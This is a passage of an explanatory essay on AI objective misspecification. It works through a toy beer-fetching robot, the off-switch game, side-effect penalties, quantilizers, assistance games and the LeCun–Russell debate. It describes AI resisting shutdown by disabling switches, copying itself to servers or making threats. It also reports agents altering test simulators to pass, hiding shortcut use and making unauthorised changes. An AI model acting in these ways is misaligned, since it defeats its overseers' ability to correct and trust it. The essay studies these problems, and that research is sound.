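In the 2019 exchange, Russell described his coffee robot's situation as a toy decision problem. The robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. A person will switch it off with some probability, and the robot has a button that can switch off the person.

Let p be the probability that the robot delivers the coffee if nobody interferes, and q the probability that the person switches it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, it succeeds with probability p(1 − q). If it presses the button, it succeeds with probability p. The button therefore gains it

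p − p(1 − q) = pq

which is more than zero whenever p and q are. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, the gain is 0.0095. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" and stressed how little it needs. The robot has no fear of death, no hatred and no wish for power.

Zador asked who says that switching off the human is the optimal solution. Russell answered that it is optimal in the problem as he had defined it. He was right, because in that problem pressing the button has no downside and always works. To account for Zador's point, suppose that going for the button lowers the chance of coffee by d, through delay or because other people intervene. The robot should then press it only if d is less than pq. With the same numbers, the robot should attack the customers in Starbucks only if doing so lowers its chance of getting the coffee by less than one percentage point, and in a real café the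 reduction would surely be larger.

A robot could also protect its switch without violence. Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field round it, and Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. Software has even easier options. *The shutdown problem* lists making promises or threats, copying the agent to new servers and blocking people's access to its power supply. The robot needs only one option whose d is smaller than pq, and a more capable agent has more to choose from. However, an agent has no reason to protect the switch unless its model of the world includes one.

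*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines what produces the incentive. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

For a robot that is certain that U is positive, acting at once is worth U and waiting is worth πU, where π is the probability that the human lets it proceed. Waiting is as good as acting only if π is exactly 1, which means that the human never presses the switch by mistake. If there is any chance of a mistake, the robot does better to bypass the switch. This robot resists even though, unlike the coffee robot, it is trying to do what is good for the human. Resisting would sometimes be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the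 example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

The result changes if the robot is unsure what the human wants. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −5, perhaps because the plan involves the neighbour. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the human reliably stops bad plans and allows good ones, waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.9, because the human will block the −5. The robot therefore gains 0.5 by leaving the switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a later version of the game in which humans make mistakes, and finds that uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its switch but need not be sufficient.

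The beer robot has no such uncertainty. When its owner runs towards it shouting, it can conclude that the owner is about to interfere, but its objective gives it no way to treat the shouting as evidence that the beer matters less than it had supposed.

### What happens to everything the objective omits

The beer calculation compares a few plans and leaves out one neighbour. Russell (2014) argued more generally, in *Of myths and moonshine*, that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad for them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a similar theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

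In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, such as health, beauty or beer. A person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy objective, which stands in for what the person wants but covers only some of the attributes. The proxy rises with each attribute it covers, and the robot changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

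Their first result is that, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final. In the beer errand, the scarce resource might be time, some of which the robot can save by being rougher with the neighbour.

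Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its floor may still be tolerable, so a second theorem deals with how bad things get. It needs a condition they call compactness. Roughly, for any level of utility, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. Under this condition, maximising any fixed proxy that omits something will eventually take the person's utility below any chosen level, provided the floor for an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise.

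Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because those are easier to measure. The sum of the squares of the four attributes may not exceed 100, so their total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If attributes can fall to zero, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total of 14.1. A system that began with 1 of revenue, 1 of engagement, 7 of diversity and 7 of wellbeing would therefore see its total fall from 16 to 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell quickly, so early results would have looked encouraging.

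The theorem is less alarming given its conditions. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer summarised the paper as showing roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. The meta-review recorded a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections. The first is that maximising a proxy can make a world better off even when compactness holds. Neth describes a world with two valuable features, happiness and beauty, in which a planner measures only happiness. Maximising happiness leaves it at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its total rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't fall below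 0. The second objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can obviously fail in worlds that have such a limit.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. At least one omitted feature must currently be above its floor, and any possible world with that feature at its floor must be worse than the present one. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The beer errand fits this condition well, because the neighbour is currently unhurt and no improvement in the supply of beer would make up for the worst a robot could do to them. But as Neth says, these results concern the long run and give no rate at which things get worse. A ten-minute errand may end long before anything reaches its floor.

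Other critics dispute Russell's original remark. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that a system is likely to push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This objection applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model, which leaves out uncertainty, but it is weaker against the expected-utility calculation, where the robot is unsure about everything and still prefers force. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether the remark holds when the variables need only take plausible values. One beer is a very plausible value, but the robot is maximising the probability of getting it, and a probability as close as possible to 1 is an extreme demand.

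Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much information a designer would need to supply to specify everything that matters. In their model, a safe objective has to identify safe outcomes and include alternatives, because any given outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. For an AI agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to infer the value of any other. Under that assumption, a robot could learn that it must not hit the neighbour on the left without learning anything about hitting the neighbour on the right. They also examine a case where the robot generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the information required would still be huge, but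 they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. People teach children not to hit with far fewer than a billion examples, so the amount of information a designer must supply depends heavily on how well a machine can generalise.

### What the calculation takes for granted

All these derivations hold the objective fixed while the agent acts. Russell said in the 2019 exchange that this is the standard model in AI textbooks, and that the remedy is to change the model. LeCun replied that organisations revise objectives all the time. He noted that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both points are fair, and both are consistent with the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which concerns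 fixed proxies. They show that a person who keeps updating the proxy can do better, as long as the robot neither prevents the updates nor changes the world faster than the person can react.

The calculation also assumes that the robot searches every possible plan. A robot that can only get beer from the fridge or the shop cannot rob anyone, however little it values the neighbour. Marklund and colleagues emphasise that in their model random or simple behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence. An untrained humanoid robot would most likely just fall over. Their example of a competent system is a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. The agent has to understand the grid rather well to find its plan. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its code so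 that the code still passes.

Finally, the robot has learned no restraint. It lists robbery beside shopping and compares the two scores. People seldom do this. Robbery does not occur to a flatmate who goes out for beer, so the flatmate never weighs its 3% greater reliability against the risk from the police. LeCun expected advanced machines to have a trainable part in their objective, through which people could teach them to behave. In the formula, such training might give λ a large value or remove robbery from the list before the robot scores anything. Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that today's systems usually stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly optimise a consequentialist objective in use, though some researchers worry that they may act as if they did. A robot that uses the formula could also have learned good habits, but the formula does not supply them, and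 a robot that had only the formula would choose robbery because it scores 0.03 higher.

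## Attempts to repair the goal

The beer robot prefers robbery to the shop by 0.98 to 0.95. Someone who wants to repair it can change those scores by adding to the objective, or can stop the robot from simply taking the plan with the highest score. Researchers have worked on such repairs since at least 1994. (As before, the robot's own numbers are invented.)

### Forbidding harm

The obvious repair is a ban on hurting people. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made this the first of his Three Laws of Robotics and ranked it above the duty to obey orders. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn the ban into constraints that a planning program could follow. Their examples were a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files.

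"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" relies mainly on a constraint called "dont-disturb", which names a condition that the agent must never make false. For example, a computer's owner might require every file to exist either on the disk or on a backup tape. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against every constraint. If deleting a file would break the rule, the planner can copy the file to tape first. If it can't find a way to make an action safe, it drops the action and looks for another plan. If there is no safe plan, the agent refuses the order. A weaker constraint, "restore", requires the agent to undo its changes afterwards, unless doing so conflicts with the order.

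For the beer errand, the constraint would forbid the robot to injure anyone who is unhurt. This rules out attacking the neighbour, however much that would improve the chance of getting a beer. But a maximising robot takes the next-best plan. It could lock the shopkeeper in the storeroom, walk past the queue and take a bottle from the shelf. This injures nobody and works with probability 0.97, which still beats 0.95. A "restore" constraint would at least make the robot let the shopkeeper out afterwards. If the owner bans locking people up as well as injuring them, the robot might empty the shop by shouting "Fire!", which works with probability 0.96.

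Weld and Etzioni's planner accepts any plan that reaches the goal and respects the constraints instead of searching for the best one, partly because that search might have to examine every possible plan. A robot of this kind has no preference between the storeroom and the shop.

A strict ban also works only in a predictable world. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete information, that nothing else changes the world, and that the agent's actions have exactly the effects it expects. On a real pavement, a heavy robot always has some chance of knocking somebody over. If the ban covers any chance of injury, the robot can never leave the house. If it covers only chances above one in a million, someone has to choose that number, and the robot will ignore every smaller risk. Weld and Etzioni wrote that the most important question they had left open was how to weaken these assumptions.

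Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni were doubtful about giving an agent this duty, because it might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working. They conjectured that users would find its vigilance "extremely annoying".

A ban on injury still has the clear advantage of holding even if the owner hates the neighbour and would be glad of the robbery. That alone makes a few firm prohibitions worth having, as long as something else deals with the plans that nobody thought to prohibit.

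### A price on every change

An impact penalty could deal with those plans. The designer adds a term to the objective that makes changing the world costly to the agent, without listing the changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

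Here d measures how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β scales the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues want the penalty to stop a robot crossing a room from breaking a vase it could go round with little delay, but not to stop a robot making an omelette from breaking the eggs it needs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the time saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

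Suppose shopping has an impact of 0.02 (the shop has one bottle fewer), locking up the shopkeeper 0.05, and robbing the neighbour 0.30. The robot's scores then depend on β.

| β | Shop | Storeroom | Force | Do nothing | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0 | Force |
| 0.1 | 0.948 | 0.965 | 0.95 | 0 | Storeroom |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0 | Shop |
| 50 | −0.05 | −1.53 | −14.02 | 0 | Do nothing |

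The robot goes to the shop for any β in the wide range from about 0.67 to 47.5, and the designer did not have to anticipate storerooms. But the result depends on the impact figures, which a real designer would need a way to calculate.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability. Let R(x; y) stand for how easily the agent can get the world from state x to state y. It is 1 if the world is already in state y, a little less if y is a few steps away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. The impact is then

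d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

where the sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. In words, d is the average amount of reachability that the world has lost. Breaking the neighbour's arm puts every state in which the arm is whole out of reach for weeks, whereas buying a bottle puts very little out of reach.

A simpler measure checks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But it gives the same maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. With the simpler measure, it took the shortest path and pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck for good. With relative reachability,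 it took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still move it.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. One option is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating sushi is irreversible, so under relative reachability the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. A beer robot with this baseline would likewise have a reason to stop the neighbour from opening their own beer.

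Designers can instead penalize the agent for differences between the world and what it would have been if the agent had never done anything. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as an impact for as long as it stayed intact. A beer robot might likewise deliver the beer and then take it away, because its owner would have had no beer without the robot.

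Neither problem appeared when the agent compared each action with doing nothing at that one step, a baseline called stepwise inaction. The agent then has to look ahead, because a vase it has just put on the belt is still whole one step later. A flaw remains, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the agent driving the car does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it.

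One version of relative reachability penalizes only changes that the agent cannot undo. The storeroom plan might incur no penalty, because the robot can unlock the door ten minutes later, and the shopkeeper's fright counts only if the robot's model of the world includes it. What an agent can undo also depends on its abilities, so a robot that could mend a broken arm perfectly within the hour would incur little penalty for breaking one.

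### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They begin with designers who get an objective wrong, see the results and correct it. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken the factory's equipment. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue other objectives, even while nobody knows which of them is the right one. Its reward for taking action a in state s is

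R(s, a) − β × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could still do at the i-th other goal after taking action a in state s. The scale is the sum of these values if the agent does nothing. The other goals can be random because many goals depend on the same things. For example, breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals but found that five were enough.

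AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. If someone is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch greatly increases what the robot could achieve later, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Turner and colleagues compared AUP in five gridworlds with an agent that had no penalty and one that used relative reachability, with a baseline in which the agent never acts.

| Test | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
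|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without wedging a crate in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Leave the off switch alone | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Save a vase without putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Let a moving pallet get to the person waiting for it | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too, once it had AUP's baseline and its penalty for gains. The second test, which puts a person in the robot's path, closely resembles the case of the guest in the hallway. But the AUP agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its very small world, and a version without such a model disabled the off switch.

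The penalty could also stop the agent from reaching the goal, as it did whenever β exceeded 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent's chance of achieving anything else, so the agent incurred the full penalty, β. The net reward for success was therefore 1 − β, which is negative when β is above 1.

Success in a gridworld with a few dozen states is little evidence that a method would work on a street. *SafeLife*, a harder test, builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agents trained for *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) did their tasks well but caused large side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. They measured how much each agent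 disturbed patterns of green cells that were not part of its task.

The results varied by task. Where new cells kept appearing at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. In a task that involved removing red cells, AUP cut side effects by only a quarter. In a third task, the AUP agent caused 63% of the ordinary agent's side effects but also earned less reward. A much cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, reduced side effects more than AUP did in the last two tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. Where cells appeared by themselves, the agent with the crude penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward. When Turner and colleagues set AUP's weight too high, the agent stopped moving.

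An impact penalty can reduce harms that nobody listed, but its designer has to find a weight at which the robot still fetches the beer. The way it protects the neighbour is also odd, because relative reachability and AUP both measure what the robot could still bring about. The neighbour's broken arm therefore matters only because it limits the robot's options. The same injury could carry quite different penalties for two people if one of them was of no use for anything the robot might do.

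Most of this work dates from a time when an agent learned one small world from scratch. Research on side effects in agents built on language models has mostly tested the finished agents, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. Some recent papers adapt the older ideas. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) modifies AUP's penalty, raising its weight after harmful actions and lowering it after safe ones while the agent works. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies AI agents' actions by whether they are reversible.

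### Aiming for good enough

Another approach leaves the scores alone and changes how the robot uses them. Suppose the robot accepts any plan with at least a 0.9 chance of getting the beer. Going to the shop qualifies, at 0.95, but so does robbing the neighbour, at 0.98. The robot no longer prefers violence, but it may still choose it. Raising the threshold to 0.96 makes matters worse, because it rules out the shop and leaves only the crimes.

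The owner could add a rule for choosing among the acceptable plans, such as taking the one with the least impact. With a threshold of 0.9 and the impact figures above, the robot would go to the shop, and nobody would have to choose β. This may be the best use of a threshold, but it requires a good measure of impact.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a different solution, an agent called a quantilizer. Krakovna and colleagues describe it as taking an action from the top quantile instead of the best action. For the beer errand, the designer would start with a large collection of ordinary plans, such as the ways people actually get a beer. The robot ranks them by their chance of success, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random.

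Suppose that one ordinary plan in 10,000 is violent and that q is 0.1. Out of 10,000 plans, the robot keeps the best 1,000. At worst, the violent plan is among them, and the robot then picks it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In general, if p is the proportion of ordinary plans that are violent,

P(violence) ≤ p / q = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

A maximiser choosing from the same 10,000 plans would pick the violent one every time if it had the highest score.

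The same limit applies to locking up shopkeepers, shouting "Fire!" and any other harm that is just as rare in ordinary behaviour, so it doesn't depend on how anyone defines violence. By the same reasoning, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes on average at most ten times as much harm as a robot that picks ordinary plans at random, however the harm is measured.

If a million households each sent a robot out for beer once a day, a limit of one assault per thousand trips would still allow a thousand assaults daily. The designer could raise q to make the robot safer, but at q = 1 it merely imitates ordinary behaviour, which includes sometimes forgetting the beer. At q = 0.0001 the robot keeps only the best plan out of 10,000, and the limit on the probability of assault rises to 1, which offers no protection.

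A defender of quantilizers would reply that far fewer than one beer errand in 10,000 ends in robbery. If the true figure is one in ten million, the limit with q = 0.1 falls to one in a million. This is a good reply for beer, because people have fetched it many times and rarely done harm. It is weaker for jobs that nobody has done before, or that people usually do badly, because the guarantee depends on the quality of the plans the quantilizer draws from. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method helps to prevent side effects but gives no way to measure them.

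### Treating the order as evidence

In all of these repairs, the robot takes as given that its owner wants a beer, and the designer limits what it may do to get one. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot has to infer them from what the human says and does, so it treats "Get me a beer" as evidence about those preferences rather than as the objective. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", and the off-switch game is a small, related model.

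Suppose the robot gives probability p to the idea that its owner doesn't mind robbery, in which case taking the neighbour's beer is worth 0.98. If the owner does mind, the robbery is worth −5. The shop is worth 0.95 either way. The value of robbery is then

0.98p − 5(1 − p)

which exceeds 0.95 only if p is above about 0.995. Callous and decent owners ask for beer in the same words, so the order leaves p roughly where it was. Even a robot that thinks its owner as likely as not to approve of robbery will go to the shop, although nobody has forbidden anything. If it did set off for the neighbour's door and the owner ran after it shouting, p would fall, which would give the robot a reason to turn back.

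The robot can also infer people's preferences from the state in which it finds the world, using a method that Shah and others published in 2019 and that Turner and colleagues describe. If there are vases standing about, people must have taken care not to knock them over. Similarly, if the neighbour has kept beer at home for years and nobody has broken in for it, the robot can conclude that people in the area don't get their beer by burglary.

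Inverse reward design treats the designer's stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, the agent considers other objectives that would have fitted its training environment equally well. If a robot trained only in houses with full fridges finds an empty one, it should therefore consider that its designers may have wanted it to fetch beer without hurting anyone, rather than by the surest route. The method assumes that the stated objective was right for the training houses, so if the designer made a mistake there, the robot will treat the mistaken objective as correct.

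The usual objection to assistance games is that the robot can stop being uncertain about what its owner wants. After a thousand errands it may be almost sure, and in the off-switch game a robot that is sure has nothing to gain by letting the human decide. This is harmless if the robot is right. People would rather have a flatmate who is quite certain that nobody wants the neighbour robbed than one who has doubts.

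The trouble comes when the robot is certain and wrong, which can happen if it never considered the truth as a possibility. If it only considers theories in which its owner cares about beer, money and time, no amount of evidence can teach it that the neighbour matters. When the owner runs up shouting, the robot may conclude that it has picked the wrong brand. Turner and colleagues raise this problem, citing a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey, and see an advantage in AUP because it does not need a correct model of what people value.

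A designer could have the robot always reserve some probability for preferences it has not thought of. That would help, but the designer would have to reserve enough that the robot doesn't ignore the shouting, without reserving so much that it constantly calls home while shopping. The designer could also make the robot stop whenever its owner objects, whatever it believes about the reason. That rule doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty, and is a prohibition of the kind that Weld and Etzioni had in mind.

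Assistance also leaves open whom the robot should assist. In the calculation above, p concerns the owner's preferences. If the owner doesn't care what happens to the neighbour, a robot that learns this correctly will rob the neighbour. To prevent that, the designer has to give the neighbour's preferences some weight of their own, or go back to a ban.

### Principles in writing

Developers of today's language models train them on a vast amount of text and then on feedback about their answers from people and other AI models, rather than writing an objective with a term for each neighbour. According to Overman and Bayati, Bai and colleagues showed in 2022 that written principles can partly replace constant human judgement, because an AI model can use the principles to give the feedback.

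OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, which first appeared in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the company's reasoning. No user or developer can override some of the rules, including those against contributing to direct physical harm and against breaking the law. Most of the others are defaults, which people can change. OpenAI also expects a model to fill in the details of an incomplete order by itself, while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

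Under the guidance on side effects, models should minimise irreversible actions, keep their actions in proportion to the objective and avoid bad surprises. They should weigh these considerations against finishing the task quickly and well. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further update to the Spec on August 18, 2026, but describe no changes concerning side effects.

A beer robot that followed this document would behave well. The fixed rules exclude robbing the neighbour and locking up the shopkeeper, and taking a second bottle in case the first was alcohol-free would be out of proportion to the errand. The guidance draws on several of the older repairs by banning the worst acts and favouring reversible ones. But it gives no β, so how much delay to accept to avoid an irreversible step depends on the model's judgement, and therefore on its training.

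OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match the Spec. Training may lag behind the text, cannot cover every situation, and can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that later lead it to behave wrongly. This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the robot that brought bleach. Google reported in October 2026 that a misplaced penalty during training had made a model mention shortcuts less often without reducing how often it used them.

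Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the guidance on side effects works. OpenAI's published tests for compliance with the Spec cover only text conversations, and the company tests the behaviour of agents internally. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), by other researchers, measured something close to this by giving 11 language models from several companies 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task had a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked every change the model made against it.

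The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Rates of unauthorised change ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since. Every model had written instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, yet on ambiguous tasks the models went ahead without asking 38.8% of the time. One such task was to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when she had sent two with that subject. The test is strict enough to count a helpful extra comment on a linked ticket as a violation, and it does not measure whether anyone came to harm. When the researchers counted only changes visible outside the user's organisation, the overall rate of unauthorised change fell to 7.6%.

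Coding agents overstep in similar ways. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that on some system tasks, agents created unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79% of runs while still appearing to finish the job.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested a written policy of asking for confirmation on three of the models. The policy cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the rate at which the models achieved the user's goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. A beer robot following this policy would take other people's bottles much less often, but it would also fail to bring a beer more often. A policy of previewing each change before making it reduced task completion less, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of the three models.

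## Would a capable machine not know what was meant?

All these repairs take it for granted that someone could build the beer robot in the first place. Many people who hear the story doubt it. A machine clever enough to work out where there is beer, foresee a struggle with the neighbour and win it should also be clever enough to know that its owner wanted nothing of the kind. In steps, the objection goes like this:

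1. Fetching beer in the open world, where fridges may be empty and shops may be shut, takes a broad understanding of things and people.
2. A broad understanding of people includes knowing that the owner does not want a neighbour hurt.
3. Therefore, a robot that could carry out the violent plan would not carry it out.

The argument's claims about understanding are hard to fault, but it also needs the premise that a robot will act on what it knows its owner wants. A robot that plans a robbery has to know that neighbours own things, hold on to them and complain to the police. It also has to know its owner fairly well, if only to guess whether the owner will try to switch it off. But burglars also know that householders don't want to lose their jewellery, and they use that knowledge to steal it when nobody is home.

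### Who would build such a robot?

Yann LeCun's version of the objection does not need that premise, because it relies on the designers' understanding rather than the robot's. In the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that Russell's coffee robot would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". His tone was partly a response to Russell, who had told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained the coffee argument to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun wanted to make clear that he had understood it.

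LeCun also had plans in case the safeguards failed. People could attack the machine's physical parts, and he noted that a virus can kill a person despite being vastly less intelligent. People could also build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. He expected the second machine to win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, acted more or less as referee. He took Russell's worry to be that such guard machines would carry weapons and could have bad objectives of their own. LeCun compared them instead to police with jurisdiction over machines only.

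A guard robot might well stop the beer robot at the neighbour's door, but somebody has to get the guard's objective right as well. A guard that minimised robberies by robots could do so by disabling every robot that left home, including those on their way to the shop.

Richard Mallah, who also took part, thought that there were too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that the money to be made would push people to sell AI before it was safe enough. On his account, even competent designers could produce unsafe AI if they were in a hurry.

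LeCun insisted that nobody creates a threat to humanity's existence except by design. Russell replied that nobody founded fossil-fuel companies to endanger the human race, but they maximise profit. He argued that they foresaw global warming five decades ago, planned for it and campaigned successfully to go on burning carbon. If Russell has the history right, the example also counts against the idea that understanding a harm is enough to prevent it.

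Tony Zador said that the killer coffee robot, asked for two numbers that add up to 4, would offer 642 and −638. The answer is correct, but there are many more natural ones. His objection is a claim about how often violence would be the best plan. Alex Turner, who worked on the penalty for disabling off switches, later wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have argued about how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. For the beer errand, the sums above support Zador's view on most evenings, since a robot with later errands to lose goes to the shop instead of using violence.

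### Knowing and caring

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker calls stories of this kind "self-refuting" because they need people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also need an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but causes havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". In one of his examples, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In his view, balancing goals that pull in different directions is part of being intelligent, so engineers could not build a clever machine and leave that skill out by mistake.

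The beer robot, however, has only one goal. However good it is at weighing goals against each other, it has no concern for the neighbour to weigh against fetching the beer. Pinker gives the reason earlier in the essay, where he argues that clever machines need not want to dominate anyone, because goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and being smart is not the same as wanting something. If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it is hard to see why it should bring concern for the neighbour.

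Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, makes the charge of incoherence much more forcefully. The nanny is a superintelligence with the goal of maximising human pleasure, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this as the way to universal happiness, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. He cites an earlier dispute about a hypothetical machine that is trained to recognise smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny molecular smileys. Bill Hibbard objected in 2006 that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

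Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had invented the smiley machine, replied that people like Hibbard were imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible observer who reads the program, sees that it will do something awful and decides to ignore it. Loosemore thinks no ghost is necessary, because the programmers could add code that checks the machine's plans against their stated intentions. Yudkowsky had recommended something similar, but he warned that a machine that maximised its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains without checking first.

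Yudkowsky and Loosemore are talking about two different designs. Yudkowsky is right if the robot scores points for approval, because it will then look for the easiest way to get approval or to avoid being refused. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary wish-granting machine with a regret button. The machine treats a press of the button as a terrible outcome, and when the user reaches for it, a burning beam drops on the user's head before they can press it. Loosemore is right if the robot cannot take a bottle from anyone until its owner has said yes, at least as long as the owner answers freely. The checking code is then a prohibition of the kind that Weld and Etzioni proposed. It protects the neighbour because the designers put it there, and it does not show that a clever robot would have spared the neighbour without it.

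Loosemore mainly attacks what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. Any real reasoner knows that its concepts are fuzzy, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it had to cut its calculations short. Yet when the programmers tell the nanny that the drip must come from a design error, the story requires it to reply "I don't care". He doubts that a coherent mind could know it was fallible and still behave this way.

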